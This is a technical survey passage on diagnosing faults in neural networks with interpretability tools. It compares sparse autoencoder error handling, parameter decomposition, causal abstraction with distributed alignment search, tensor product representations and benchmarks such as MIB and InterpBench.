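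The reconstruction error's share of influence can differ greatly from its share of the variance. An error with 10% of the variance could supply most of the input to one latent and almost none of the input to another, depending on the directions they read. Diagnosing a particular failure therefore requires calculating the error's influence within that failure's circuit, because the average for the SAE may be far off.

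Engels and colleagues write that circuit analysis relies on "large noise terms that complicate circuit interpretation". They tried to predict the errors at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from the SAE reconstructions of the parts that feed into it: the preceding residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Each explained at most about 10% of the total error. That might add a few useful edges leading into an error node but would leave most of the node unexplained.

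### Four ways for a diagnosis to treat the error

A system description has to handle the reconstruction error e, whether by dropping it, copying it from the observed run, listing it as a component or allowing for it with a tolerance. The comparison below uses invented numbers, not experimental results.

Suppose a later layer computes a score for "Rome" by adding u, the contribution of the latents, and v, the contribution of the error. On prompts the network handles well, v stays between −1 and 1. On one such prompt, u is 5 and v is 0.7, so the score is 5.7. On a failed prompt, u is again 5, but v is −3 because of a fault upstream that no latent represents, so the score is 2. All the latents have the values their labels predict, and the later layer adds correctly both times.

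| Treatment of the error | Diagnoses on the healthy prompt | Diagnoses on the failed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | {later layer} | {later layer} |
| Copy it from the run | ∅ (no fault) | ∅ (no fault) |
| List it as a component | ∅ (no fault) | {error}, {later layer} |
| Allow a tolerance of 1 | ∅ (no fault) | {later layer} |

If the description leaves out the error e, a later layer that works normally must output 5. The healthy score of 5.7 contradicts this, so the diagnosis wrongly identifies a working layer as faulty. Since e is almost never exactly zero, nearly every input would produce a contradiction like this.

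Copying the error removes these false alarms, but also the true one. The description now predicts 5 − 3 = 2, which matches the observed score, so the only diagnosis is the empty set. A researcher can still see in the attribution graph that the error node contributed −3. But the graph doesn't specify what that node should contribute, so the −3 can't be identified as a fault and is left out of the diagnosis.

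Listing the error as a component gives it a normal range. On this evidence, v should lie between −1 and 1. On the failed prompt, the error and the later layer can't both be normal, so {error, later layer} is a conflict set. Measuring v then shows that the error is abnormal. This is the only one of the four treatments that correctly locates the fault.

A diagnosis that blames an error node is not very informative, because an abnormal error can take any value and so can explain any discrepancy downstream. If each of 20 layers has an error node and the researcher has looked only at the final output, any one of the 20 errors may be a diagnosis by itself. A researcher who prefers explanations with fewer faults would rank each of them above any explanation that needs two faulty latents. The researcher can measure all 20 errors and rule most of them out. But the residual stream carries a disturbance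 forward, so several later errors may be abnormal too, and the earliest abnormal error is only the best candidate. Even a correct diagnosis identifies only the layer and token position, not what went wrong there.

With a tolerance of 1, any score between 4 and 6 is consistent with the description. This is enough to detect the failure, but the error is not on the list of components, so the failure is again attributed to the later layer. Smaller faults go undetected. If a fault changes v from 0.7 to −0.9, the score falls by 1.6 but stays within the accepted range. Tolerances also grow over several steps. Twenty errors of up to 1 each could add up to 20 if they all had the same sign. If they were independent, their typical sum would grow with the square root of their number, to about 4.5 times the size of a single error.

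The most useful approach is to list the reconstruction error as a component, measure its normal range on trusted inputs, and treat a value outside that range as a reason to change the description. Davis's program did something similar when it switched to the board's physical layout to find the solder bridge. Engels and colleagues found that the error's length can largely be predicted from the activation, so comparing the actual length with the predicted one may be a more precise test than using a fixed range. An error much longer than predicted would suggest that the dictionary is missing something on that input. But this test would miss a fault that changes only the error's direction.

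### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Reconstruction error arises because an SAE is a separate model that imitates the network's activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, avoid it by dividing up the weights themselves. If θ is the list of all the network's weights, they look for parameter components P₁, P₂ and so on, each a list of the same length, for which

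θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

When all the components are in place, this is the original network, and it gives the original output on every input.

Many divisions have this property, including a useless one in which the whole network is a single component. Dividing the weights neuron by neuron also gives an exact sum, but with polysemantic parts. Braun and colleagues therefore add two criteria. Minimality means that the network needs as few components as possible on any one input. Simplicity means that each component covers few layers and has low rank within each matrix. (A rank-one matrix reads a single direction and writes a single direction.)

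For example, a network might use one mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved might belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they would form one component. Removing that component should not change the network's output on inputs that don't use the fact. This suits diagnosis because a false belief could then be a single faulty component, and repairing it would mean changing known weights.

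Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input. It keeps only the highest-scoring components and trains them to match the original output. Braun and colleagues tested it on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. But every component needed as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on choosing the right number of components to keep.

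Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced both problems. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Subcomponent c takes the dot product of the incoming activation with V_c and outputs U_c scaled by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

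A small learned function then gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same. A subcomponent with g = 1 is therefore left unchanged, while the output must stay the same even when a subcomponent with g = 0 is weakened by any amount or removed. A penalty keeps the importances as low as possible without changing the output.

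Elhage and colleagues' toy network stores five features in two dimensions and has five mechanisms, one for each column of its weight matrix. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method 20 subcomponents, it used five, which matched the columns almost perfectly, and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. They then inserted a layer that passes on its two-dimensional input unchanged, and the method found two more subcomponents, the fewest that can add up to that layer. A transcoder could keep dividing such a layer into finer latents as its dictionary grew, because its latents don't have to add up to the original weights.

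Parts that add up exactly to a network's weights can still be chosen in more than one way. In another toy network, 50 neurons compute 100 functions. Both methods divided the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. They disagreed about the matrix leading out, where the older method found roughly one part per function and the newer one found 50 subcomponents that worked together as a single component. A fault in one function's output would therefore be located in one small part under the older method's division, but in the whole output matrix under the newer one's. Bushnaq and colleagues think the older division was wrong because of a badly chosen setting. They could compare the results with a careful analysis of a small network, which would be much harder to do for a large one.

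### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 had some importance at each token. They did not divide the embedding and output matrices.

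The subcomponents don't add up to the weights exactly, so each matrix also gets a remainder:

Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ

This remainder plays the role that e plays for an SAE, but e is a new vector for every activation, while Δ is a fixed matrix that contributes Δa for an incoming activation a. Unlike an SAE's error node, Δ therefore follows a known rule, and leaving it out changes little. The description becomes approximate again when it includes only the subcomponents that matter for a particular input.

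| Weights used, without Δ | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column uses Gao and colleagues' measure. Their SAE for GPT-4 scored 10% when it replaced the activation at one layer, while the decomposition scores 8% to 27% with every layer affected. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison is rough, because the models may have been trained with different compute efficiency. They also found that, on the same small model, the decomposition did better than transcoders under the usual training objectives but had no clear advantage when the objectives matched.

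For a diagnosis, the low numbers at the bottom of the table matter more than the 82%. The full sum is nearly exact, but it has thousands of parts. A short list of suspected parts for one prompt relies on the rest being unimportant, which is only approximately true.

### How far can the unimportant parts be trusted?

The new version tests that claim more strictly. Training still weakens the unimportant subcomponents at random, but it also searches for the combination of weakenings that damages the output most. This search resembles the limited adversary that the commenter on Drori's post recommended for circuits. The stricter test also brings the important subcomponents closer to a conflict set, but it can only weaken or remove the other subcomponents, so it doesn't cover faults that reverse or amplify them.

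The search also succeeds if it runs long enough. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. By comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, so it is unclear which of these figures to use in a diagnosis.

An example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows what a weaker test would miss. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the subcomponents responsible once with the adversarial search and once by scaling each subcomponent by its importance.

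| | Without the adversarial search | With the adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" when each is scaled by its importance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her" under adversarial weakening | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The graph with six subcomponents is easy to read. One path carries the information that the princess is female to the next position, and another detects the verb and favours a pronoun. The graph predicts "her" more confidently than the whole model does. But the other subcomponents can easily overturn the answer, so a researcher who found these six working normally could not conclude that the model should have predicted "her". The larger graph supports that conclusion better, though imperfectly, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 of its parts.

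Some of these parts could be useful components. Removing one subcomponent from the matrix that writes the last layer's attention output changes the model's top prediction from "her" to "his". Another on the same path responds to female names but also to some scientific text, so units with several jobs remain a problem. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a single subcomponent sometimes served two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers still label subcomponents by looking at examples, as they do for SAE latents, and any norms would have to come from those labels.

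The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also depends on mechanisms being used at different times. A commenter on the paper notes that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all in use at every position of every prompt. The researchers nonetheless wrote in their announcement that the approach was "more-or-less ready" to apply to models people care about.

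Decomposing a large model completely would take a great deal of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose separating out only the components that process chosen inputs, such as a single prompt or a large subtask, and leaving everything else in one large catch-all component. For a known failure, this could give a short list of components that might be responsible, using much less computation. But if the fault is in the catch-all component, the researcher would learn little more than from tracing it to an SAE's error node.

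## Causal abstraction: components taken from a hypothesized algorithm

In causal abstraction, the researcher first writes down an algorithm that could perform the task, with named variables and a rule for computing each, and then tests whether parts of the network play the roles of those variables. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and weight decompositions instead divide the network into parts first, and researchers then try to work out what each part does.

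*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the algorithm and the network as two causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes it from the others. The algorithm is the high-level model, and the network is the low-level model, with its activations as variables.

### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it does so in two steps:

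S = x + y

T = S + z

The researcher also needs an alignment map, which specifies the part of the network's activation that plays the role of S and how to read a value of S from it. An interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, tests the algorithm and the map together. The researcher copies the part assigned to S from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input, and the algorithm determines exactly what the output should become.

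Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). S is 9 on the source and z is 3 on the base, so the algorithm predicts 12. The network passes if its output changes from 6 to 12.

That result would be weaker evidence than it looks, because two other algorithms also predict 12. One adds y and z first, so its intermediate value on the source is 11, and adding the base's x gives 12. The other adds x and z first. With (4, 7, 5) as the source, the three algorithms predict 14, 13 and 11, so this swap can distinguish them.

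Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps tested

If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA on such pairs is the network's accuracy on the task.

An exact abstraction requires more than matching outputs. For every intervention i that the map can translate,

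τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i),

where τ translates states and ω translates interventions. IIA is an approximate version of this condition, because it compares only outputs and tests only a sample of swaps.

### From neurons to variables

In the simplest kind of alignment, each high-level variable gets a separate, non-overlapping group of neurons, and the remaining neurons go unused. Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment amounts to three steps: leaving out the unused neurons, merging each group into one variable, and merging values, so that many different activations might count as "true".

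They illustrate the steps with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, a and b:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b)

output = ½(h₁ + h₂ + h₃)

For the inputs 5 and 3, the neurons have values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The first step leaves out h₃ and has the output rule use a + b directly. The second merges h₁ and h₂ into one variable, and the third keeps only whether a ≥ b. The resulting algorithm checks which number is larger and outputs it.

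This algorithm, which Geiger and colleagues present as an abstraction of the network, gives the right output on every input but fails an interchange intervention. With (1, 7) as the base and (5, 3) as the source, a is larger on the source, so after the swap the algorithm outputs the base's a, which is 1. In the network, the swap sets h₁ to 2 and h₂ to 0 while h₃ stays at 8, so the output is 5. The network uses the size of the difference between the numbers, which the third step discarded. Keeping the difference as the variable's value would remove the mismatch.

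Someone diagnosing the network could easily make the same mistake, because "which number is larger" is a natural label for these two neurons and predicts every output of the healthy network. Swaps can show that a variable has the wrong range of values when ordinary tests can't.

### Searching for a rotation

Groups of whole neurons can't isolate a single variable if the network spreads each variable over several neurons that also carry other variables. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, a network computes the AND of two binary inputs with two neurons that hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) gives the neuron values (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) gives (0.34, 0.94). The output rule undoes the rotation and returns 1 only if the two recovered values add to 2.

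Suppose we want to swap the first input's value from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1). The network should then act as if its input were (1, 1) and output 1. If we copy the first neuron, the neurons hold (0.94, 0.94), the recovered values add up to about 1.77, and the output is 0. If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the neurons hold (1.28, 0.60), and the output is 1 as predicted.

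In a real network nobody knows the rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure and examine its assumptions. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. For each pair of inputs, the method multiplies the base and source activations by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), copies the coordinates assigned to the variable, and multiplies by the inverse. The network then computes its output from the altered activation. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix to minimize

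−Σ log p(y* | swap),

where y* is the output the algorithm predicts and p is the probability the network gives it. The network's own weights stay fixed. A later variant, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

A variable in DAS can therefore occupy any linear subspace of a layer, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes that made residual stream coordinates unsuitable as components.

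### What the algorithm supplies

Variables found in this way come with a specification, which the other units lacked. The algorithm defines S by its two inputs, its range of values and a rule, addition, which also applies to T. It also specifies what S should be for every input, such as 3 when the input is (1, 2, 3). A sparse-autoencoder latent for Texas had a label, but no rule connecting it to a latent for Dallas.

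Suppose component A1 computes S, component A2 computes T, and the network answers 7 for (1, 2, 3). If both components worked normally, the answer would be 6, so {A1, A2} is a conflict set and the diagnoses are {A1} and {A2}. We can distinguish between them by reading S through the alignment map, since A1 is at fault if S is 4 and A2 is at fault if S is 3. A technician distinguished between the diagnoses of the full adder in the same way, by measuring the wire between two gates.

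Using the algorithm as a norm limits how closely it can match the network. If an algorithm that always gives the right answer were an exact abstraction of the network, the network would always be right too, and there would be nothing to diagnose. An algorithm that reproduced the network's errors would describe the network better but would provide no standard for identifying them as errors. A diagnosis therefore needs an algorithm that matches the network on inputs the network handles well and differs from it on the failures. High IIA on ordinary inputs is useful evidence of such a match, but it doesn't show how well the map works on the inputs that prompted the diagnosis.

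### Guessing the algorithm

DAS tests an algorithm but can't propose one. Sutter and colleagues used a standard test case called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They tried three algorithms:

- Check each pair for a match, then compare the two results.
- Check only the first pair, then do the rest in one step.
- Copy the first object, then do the rest in one step.

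All three algorithms give the right answer on every input, but they have different variables, so a diagnosis based on each would have a different list of components. The first two can both be true of one network, because leaving out one variable of the first gives the second. A researcher could use them as fine and coarse descriptions of the same system, just as a full adder can be described in terms of gates or half-adders.

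When the maps were rotations, the first two algorithms fitted the early layers of a small trained network much better than they fitted the third layer. The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% IIA, about what random guessing would score on a true-or-false answer. The test can therefore provide evidence against a hypothesized algorithm, provided that the researcher has a better one to compare it with.

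Guessing the algorithm is harder when networks do a task differently from people. Someone who assumed that Claude 3.5 Haiku added by carrying digits, as children learn to at school, would have looked for a carry variable that may not exist, since the model's attribution graph showed a different method. For behaviours such as continuing a story, it is hard to think of candidate algorithms.

### When the map does the work

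The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. It allows any invertible function from a layer's activations to new coordinates. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without further limits, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it, as far as swaps between real inputs can show. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
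- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so it loses no information.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They defend these conditions as reasonable, though some can fail. They prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely meets the second.

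The proof relies on a map that encodes the entire input in every coordinate. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The coordinate labelled S then determines x + y, along with everything else about the input. A swap creates combinations of coordinates that no input produces naturally. The map can send each of these combinations to any unused activation, so the activation can be chosen to make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then acts as a lookup table for the predicted answers, regardless of how the network computes its own. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

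A map that exists may still be impossible to learn from data, so they also ran experiments, using invertible neural networks as maps. In the trained hierarchical-equality network, the poor fit in the third layer disappeared. More surprisingly, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. (The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a random network doesn't solve the task.)

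The result was stronger in language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB, as in "A and B … A gave it to B", or ABBA. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task. The largest began to learn it around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map had close to 100% IIA from the start of training.

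With a map like this, a researcher could find a "name order" component even in a network that doesn't usefully distinguish the two orders. If the network then gave a wrong name, the researcher might blame that component, though the only evidence for it would come from training the map.

Restricting maps to rotations avoids this problem but may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma. They cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers on a helix. Rotations may still work in these cases, since a circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. But other studies they cite, including one on recurrent networks that store sequences, found representations that appear to be fundamentally non-linear.

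### A swap through an idle neuron

Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda argued in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (2023) that even a linear map can pass the test for the wrong reason. As Sutter and colleagues summarize the objection, changing a subspace can alter the output by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature the researcher meant to change.

An example with three neurons shows how. When the input is x, the neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the network outputs the third value plus twice the second, which equals x. The first neuron tracks x but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output, but that pathway is dormant because the neuron is always zero.

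Suppose DAS selects the average of the first two neurons as the subspace for x. On the base x = 1 the neurons hold (1, 0, 1), and on the source x = 5 they hold (5, 0, 5). The swap raises the average of the first two from 0.5 to 2.5 and keeps the difference between them at 1, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as predicted. The output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%, although the network ordinarily uses only the third neuron.

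A diagnosis based on this subspace would locate the fault in the wrong place. If the third neuron failed and held 0 when x was 5, the network would output 0. The average of the first two neurons would still have its normal value of 2.5, so an investigator would conclude that the variable was correct and the output step was faulty.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. Sutter and colleagues report that Wu's group argued that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) The point about definitions is fair. If a cause is anything one can use to control the output, the average of the first two neurons is a cause in this example. But the purpose of a diagnosis is to find the part that carried the value on the run that failed,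 and by that standard the average is the wrong part.

A simple check in the example is to copy both of the first two neurons in full from the source. This gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. If swapping a subspace changes the output but swapping a larger space containing it does not, the subspace probably works through a combination of values that the network never produces on its own.

### A fault or a misreading?

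So far we have accepted or rejected the map as a whole. In practice, IIA is usually below 100% and researchers use the map anyway, so the map belongs on the list of things that might be abnormal. Call the map M, and call it normal on an input if it gives the correct value of S there. The table shows what follows for the input (1, 2, 3), where S should be 3 and the output should be 6.

| Observed | Minimal conflict sets | Diagnoses |
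|---|---|---|
| Output 7, S reads 4 | {A1, A2}, {A1, M} | {A1}, {A2, M} |
| Output 7, S reads 3 | {A1, A2}, {A2, M} | {A2}, {A1, M} |
| Output 6, S reads 4 | {A1, M}, {A2, M} | {M}, {A1, A2} |

When the output is wrong, each reading of S still makes one component the more likely source of the error, because blaming another would mean that the map is also faulty. When the output is right but the reading is odd, the simplest explanation is that the map gave the wrong value for S.

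How much to trust these preferences depends on how often the map is wrong. Suppose the network makes 200 errors on 10,000 inputs, half from A1 and half from A2, and the map is wrong about whether S is abnormal 5% of the time. Among the 200 errors, S will look abnormal for 95 of those from A1 and 5 of those from A2, so an abnormal reading will correctly point to A1 95% of the time. But S will also look abnormal on 490 of the 9,800 inputs that the network gets right, so the map is useful for locating a known error but poor at detecting errors in the first place.

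This calculation assumes that the map is as reliable on failures as on other inputs, which is doubtful because researchers fit the map and measure its IIA mostly on inputs that the network handles well. If the map is wrong on half of the failures, 50 abnormal readings will come from A1 and 50 from A2, so an abnormal reading will carry no information. A map with 95% IIA overall could easily be this bad on 2% of inputs.

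The formal definition from Geiger and colleagues has a related gap. It assigns a value of S only to activations that some input produces in the normal way, so it gives no value to an activation that a fault has pushed somewhere new. A trained rotation will still return coordinates from which one can read a number, but no swap has tested whether that number means anything.

### Simpler maps, new inputs and narrower claims

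Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Their results give some support to this restriction. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the complex maps scored almost perfectly throughout. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may have partly learned the task themselves. The researchers say they find the linear results intuitively convincing but can't justify that formally.

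Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. Ordinary held-out data is not strict enough, because the high scores in random networks came from such data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the indirect-object task on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, its IIA was low, as one would expect of a map that merely stores answers.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training on limited data will find one that works on new inputs, so the safeguard can still be useful. With the algorithm that copies the first object, a flexible map got over 99% IIA on a training set of 1,000 examples but never more than 55% on one of 1.28 million, because it could memorize only the smaller set. For a diagnosis, the most informative new inputs would be ones that resemble the failure but that the network handles correctly.

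Joshi and colleagues recommend saying exactly which kind of causal claim the evidence supports. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy, which distinguishes which things occur together, what happens if one intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. The levels apply to the network that adds three numbers as follows.

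| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| S can be read from this layer | The map's readings match x + y on many inputs |
| Changing this subspace changes the output as a change in S would | Swaps that match the algorithm, on inputs like those tested |
| The network would have answered correctly on this prompt if S had been right | A rerun of the failed prompt with S corrected, and reasons to trust the map there |

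Diagnosis requires a claim of the last kind, which Joshi and colleagues consider largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. Someone with the weights can rerun the failed prompt with a changed activation and see whether the answer improves. But to conclude that S was at fault, they also need to know that the change corrected S and nothing else. The dormant-pathway example shows how a change can repair the output without doing so.

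They also stress that evidence usually narrows the possibilities to a group of hypotheses, which they call an equivalence class. For example, swaps using the source (4, 5, 6) could not distinguish three ways of adding three numbers, but swaps using a different source could. A careful report of a diagnosis would name the hypotheses that the chosen swaps did not rule out.

### Roles and fillers

Each variable so far has held a single value, such as a sum. Sentences, formulas and programs also have structure, so a network has to represent which item occupies which position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. If the network only added together a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation.

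McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks solve it with something close to a tensor product representation, a scheme that Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed in 1990. Each item, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. The scheme multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of its role, adds up the resulting matrices, and applies a linear transformation and a constant shift:

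representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

A small example, leaving out the verb, W and b, shows how this keeps track of position. Let cats be (1, 2) and dogs (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). For "cats chase dogs", the sum is

cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [1 1; 2 2] + [3 −3; 1 −1] = [4 −2; 3 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Every entry mixes the two words. To recover the subject, average the two columns, which gives (1, 2), or cats. To recover the object, take half the difference between the columns, which gives (3, 1), or dogs. Exchanging the words gives a different matrix, [4 2; 3 −1]. Recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, and it needs only a linear operation, so this kind of structure doesn't require the very flexible maps that can align anything.

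McCoy and colleagues tested the idea with a method called DISCOVER. They choose a set of roles and train a model built on the equation above to imitate the vectors inside a network. They then replace the original vectors with the imitations and check whether the network still gives the right output. One test case was a recurrent network that compresses a list of letters into a single vector and then writes the list in reverse. They also studied seven language models, and analysed GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the most detail, in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They report that the substitutions changed the networks' behaviour little or not at all.

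They also changed individual roles. In the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's. The model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Like an interchange intervention, this tests a specific prediction about the output.

DISCOVER could also produce suitable representations for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when no training sentence had used the word that way. This is good evidence that it was not relying on a table of stored answers. However, the test was easier than the one with new names that Sutter and colleagues' map failed, because "scientist" had appeared in other roles during training.

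For diagnosis, each role is a well-typed component, since it accepts a certain kind of filler and combines with every filler by the same multiplication. The input determines which filler belongs in each role, which gives a standard for judging whether the network filled it correctly. Using roles also keeps the list of components short. A network with 1,000 words and 10 roles would need 10,000 features to represent every pairing separately, but only 1,010 vectors if it multiplies fillers by roles. A dictionary of single-word features could show that "cats" and "dogs" were both active but miss that the network had swapped their roles.

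McCoy and colleagues still have to choose the roles, just as other researchers have to guess an algorithm, and their equation only approximates the network's vectors. The equation also specifies what a finished representation should contain, but not how the layers build it. If a model reads "cats chase dogs" and answers as though the dogs were doing the chasing, the subject and object roles both hold the wrong filler. The diagnosis then lists two abnormal components, even though one mistake in assigning the roles may have caused both, and leaves out the step that assigns them.

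## How the units compare when the right answer is known

Someone who finds that a network places the Colosseum in Paris may want to predict when such errors will happen, locate the part that caused this one, or repair it without changing other answers. The same unit may not suit all three purposes. A classifier trained on the whole residual stream might predict the errors well without showing which part of the network caused them, and editing the last layer might repair an error that began much earlier. Tests distinguish a unit's usefulness for each purpose most clearly when the experimenters already know the right answer because they specified the variable, built the circuit or planted the fault themselves.

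### Locating a variable

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses interchange interventions to compare how well different units locate a variable from a specified algorithm. One task asks for the country, continent or language of a city. If researchers copy the value of the continent variable from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that its language is French.

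Three of the methods used a trained mask to choose what to swap: single coordinates of an activation, SAE latents, or principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. Distributed alignment search instead learned a subspace for each variable, and the simplest baseline swapped the whole activation. The table shows the percentage of swaps after which Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

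| Unit | Continent of a city | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Carry in two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| Single coordinates | 68 | 66 | 47 |
| SAE latents | 64 | 58 | 38 |
| Principal components | 62 | 53 | 37 |
| Whole activation | 53 | 46 | 35 |

SAE latents did worse than single coordinates on all three variables and had no general advantage elsewhere in the benchmark. This is surprising because the rotation argument implies that residual stream coordinates have no special meaning. But the mask can select many coordinates at once, so a good score shows that the selected group contains the variable, not that any one coordinate represents it.

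The learned subspaces had an advantage because distributed alignment search fits its directions to the algorithm's predictions, whereas an SAE learns its latents before anyone has chosen a variable. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat the score of distributed alignment search as a ceiling against which to compare the other methods.

The experimenters knew what their algorithm predicted, but not whether the model used that algorithm. For the carry variable, every method scored at about chance in Gemma 2 2B and showed only faint signs of success in Llama. The models may have no carry variable, or they may represent it in a form that none of these units captures.

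The benchmark's more serious gap for diagnosis is that the researchers removed every example the model answered wrongly, so the scores only measure how well each unit locates a variable when the model answers correctly. The researchers suggest extending the test to failures.

Later entries raised some of the scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search. In Llama, the team's simpler version raised the average from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries, but left the carry variable at 53%. Arad and colleagues call for more controls, warning that a nonlinear map can learn a variable the model doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues demonstrated. The team's more flexible version did no better than the simpler one on the questions about cities,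 which is mildly reassuring.

### Recovering a circuit that somebody built

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the job of every part is known from the start. Compiled weights look little like trained ones. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) describes 86 small transformers trained to implement Tracr's circuits. The training is also designed to limit how much parts outside the circuit affect the output.

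The researchers used these models to test methods for finding circuits. One method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. It identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which uses an estimate like the one Marks and colleagues used for feature circuits, did about as well as ACDC.

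Each model in *InterpBench* has only one circuit, while a language model has a great many. The benchmark is therefore more useful for ruling out bad methods than for confirming good ones, because a method that can't find the only circuit in a small network is unlikely to find one among thousands.

Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network with a known circuit for the indirect-object task, and also tested the methods on ordinary models. For the ordinary models, they plotted a circuit's faithfulness at ten sizes and measured the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness, so a lower number is better. For the network with a known circuit, they used the AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

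| Method | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour | AUROC for the true connections in the built network |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution, replacing activations with their means | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution, replacing them with values from a matched prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

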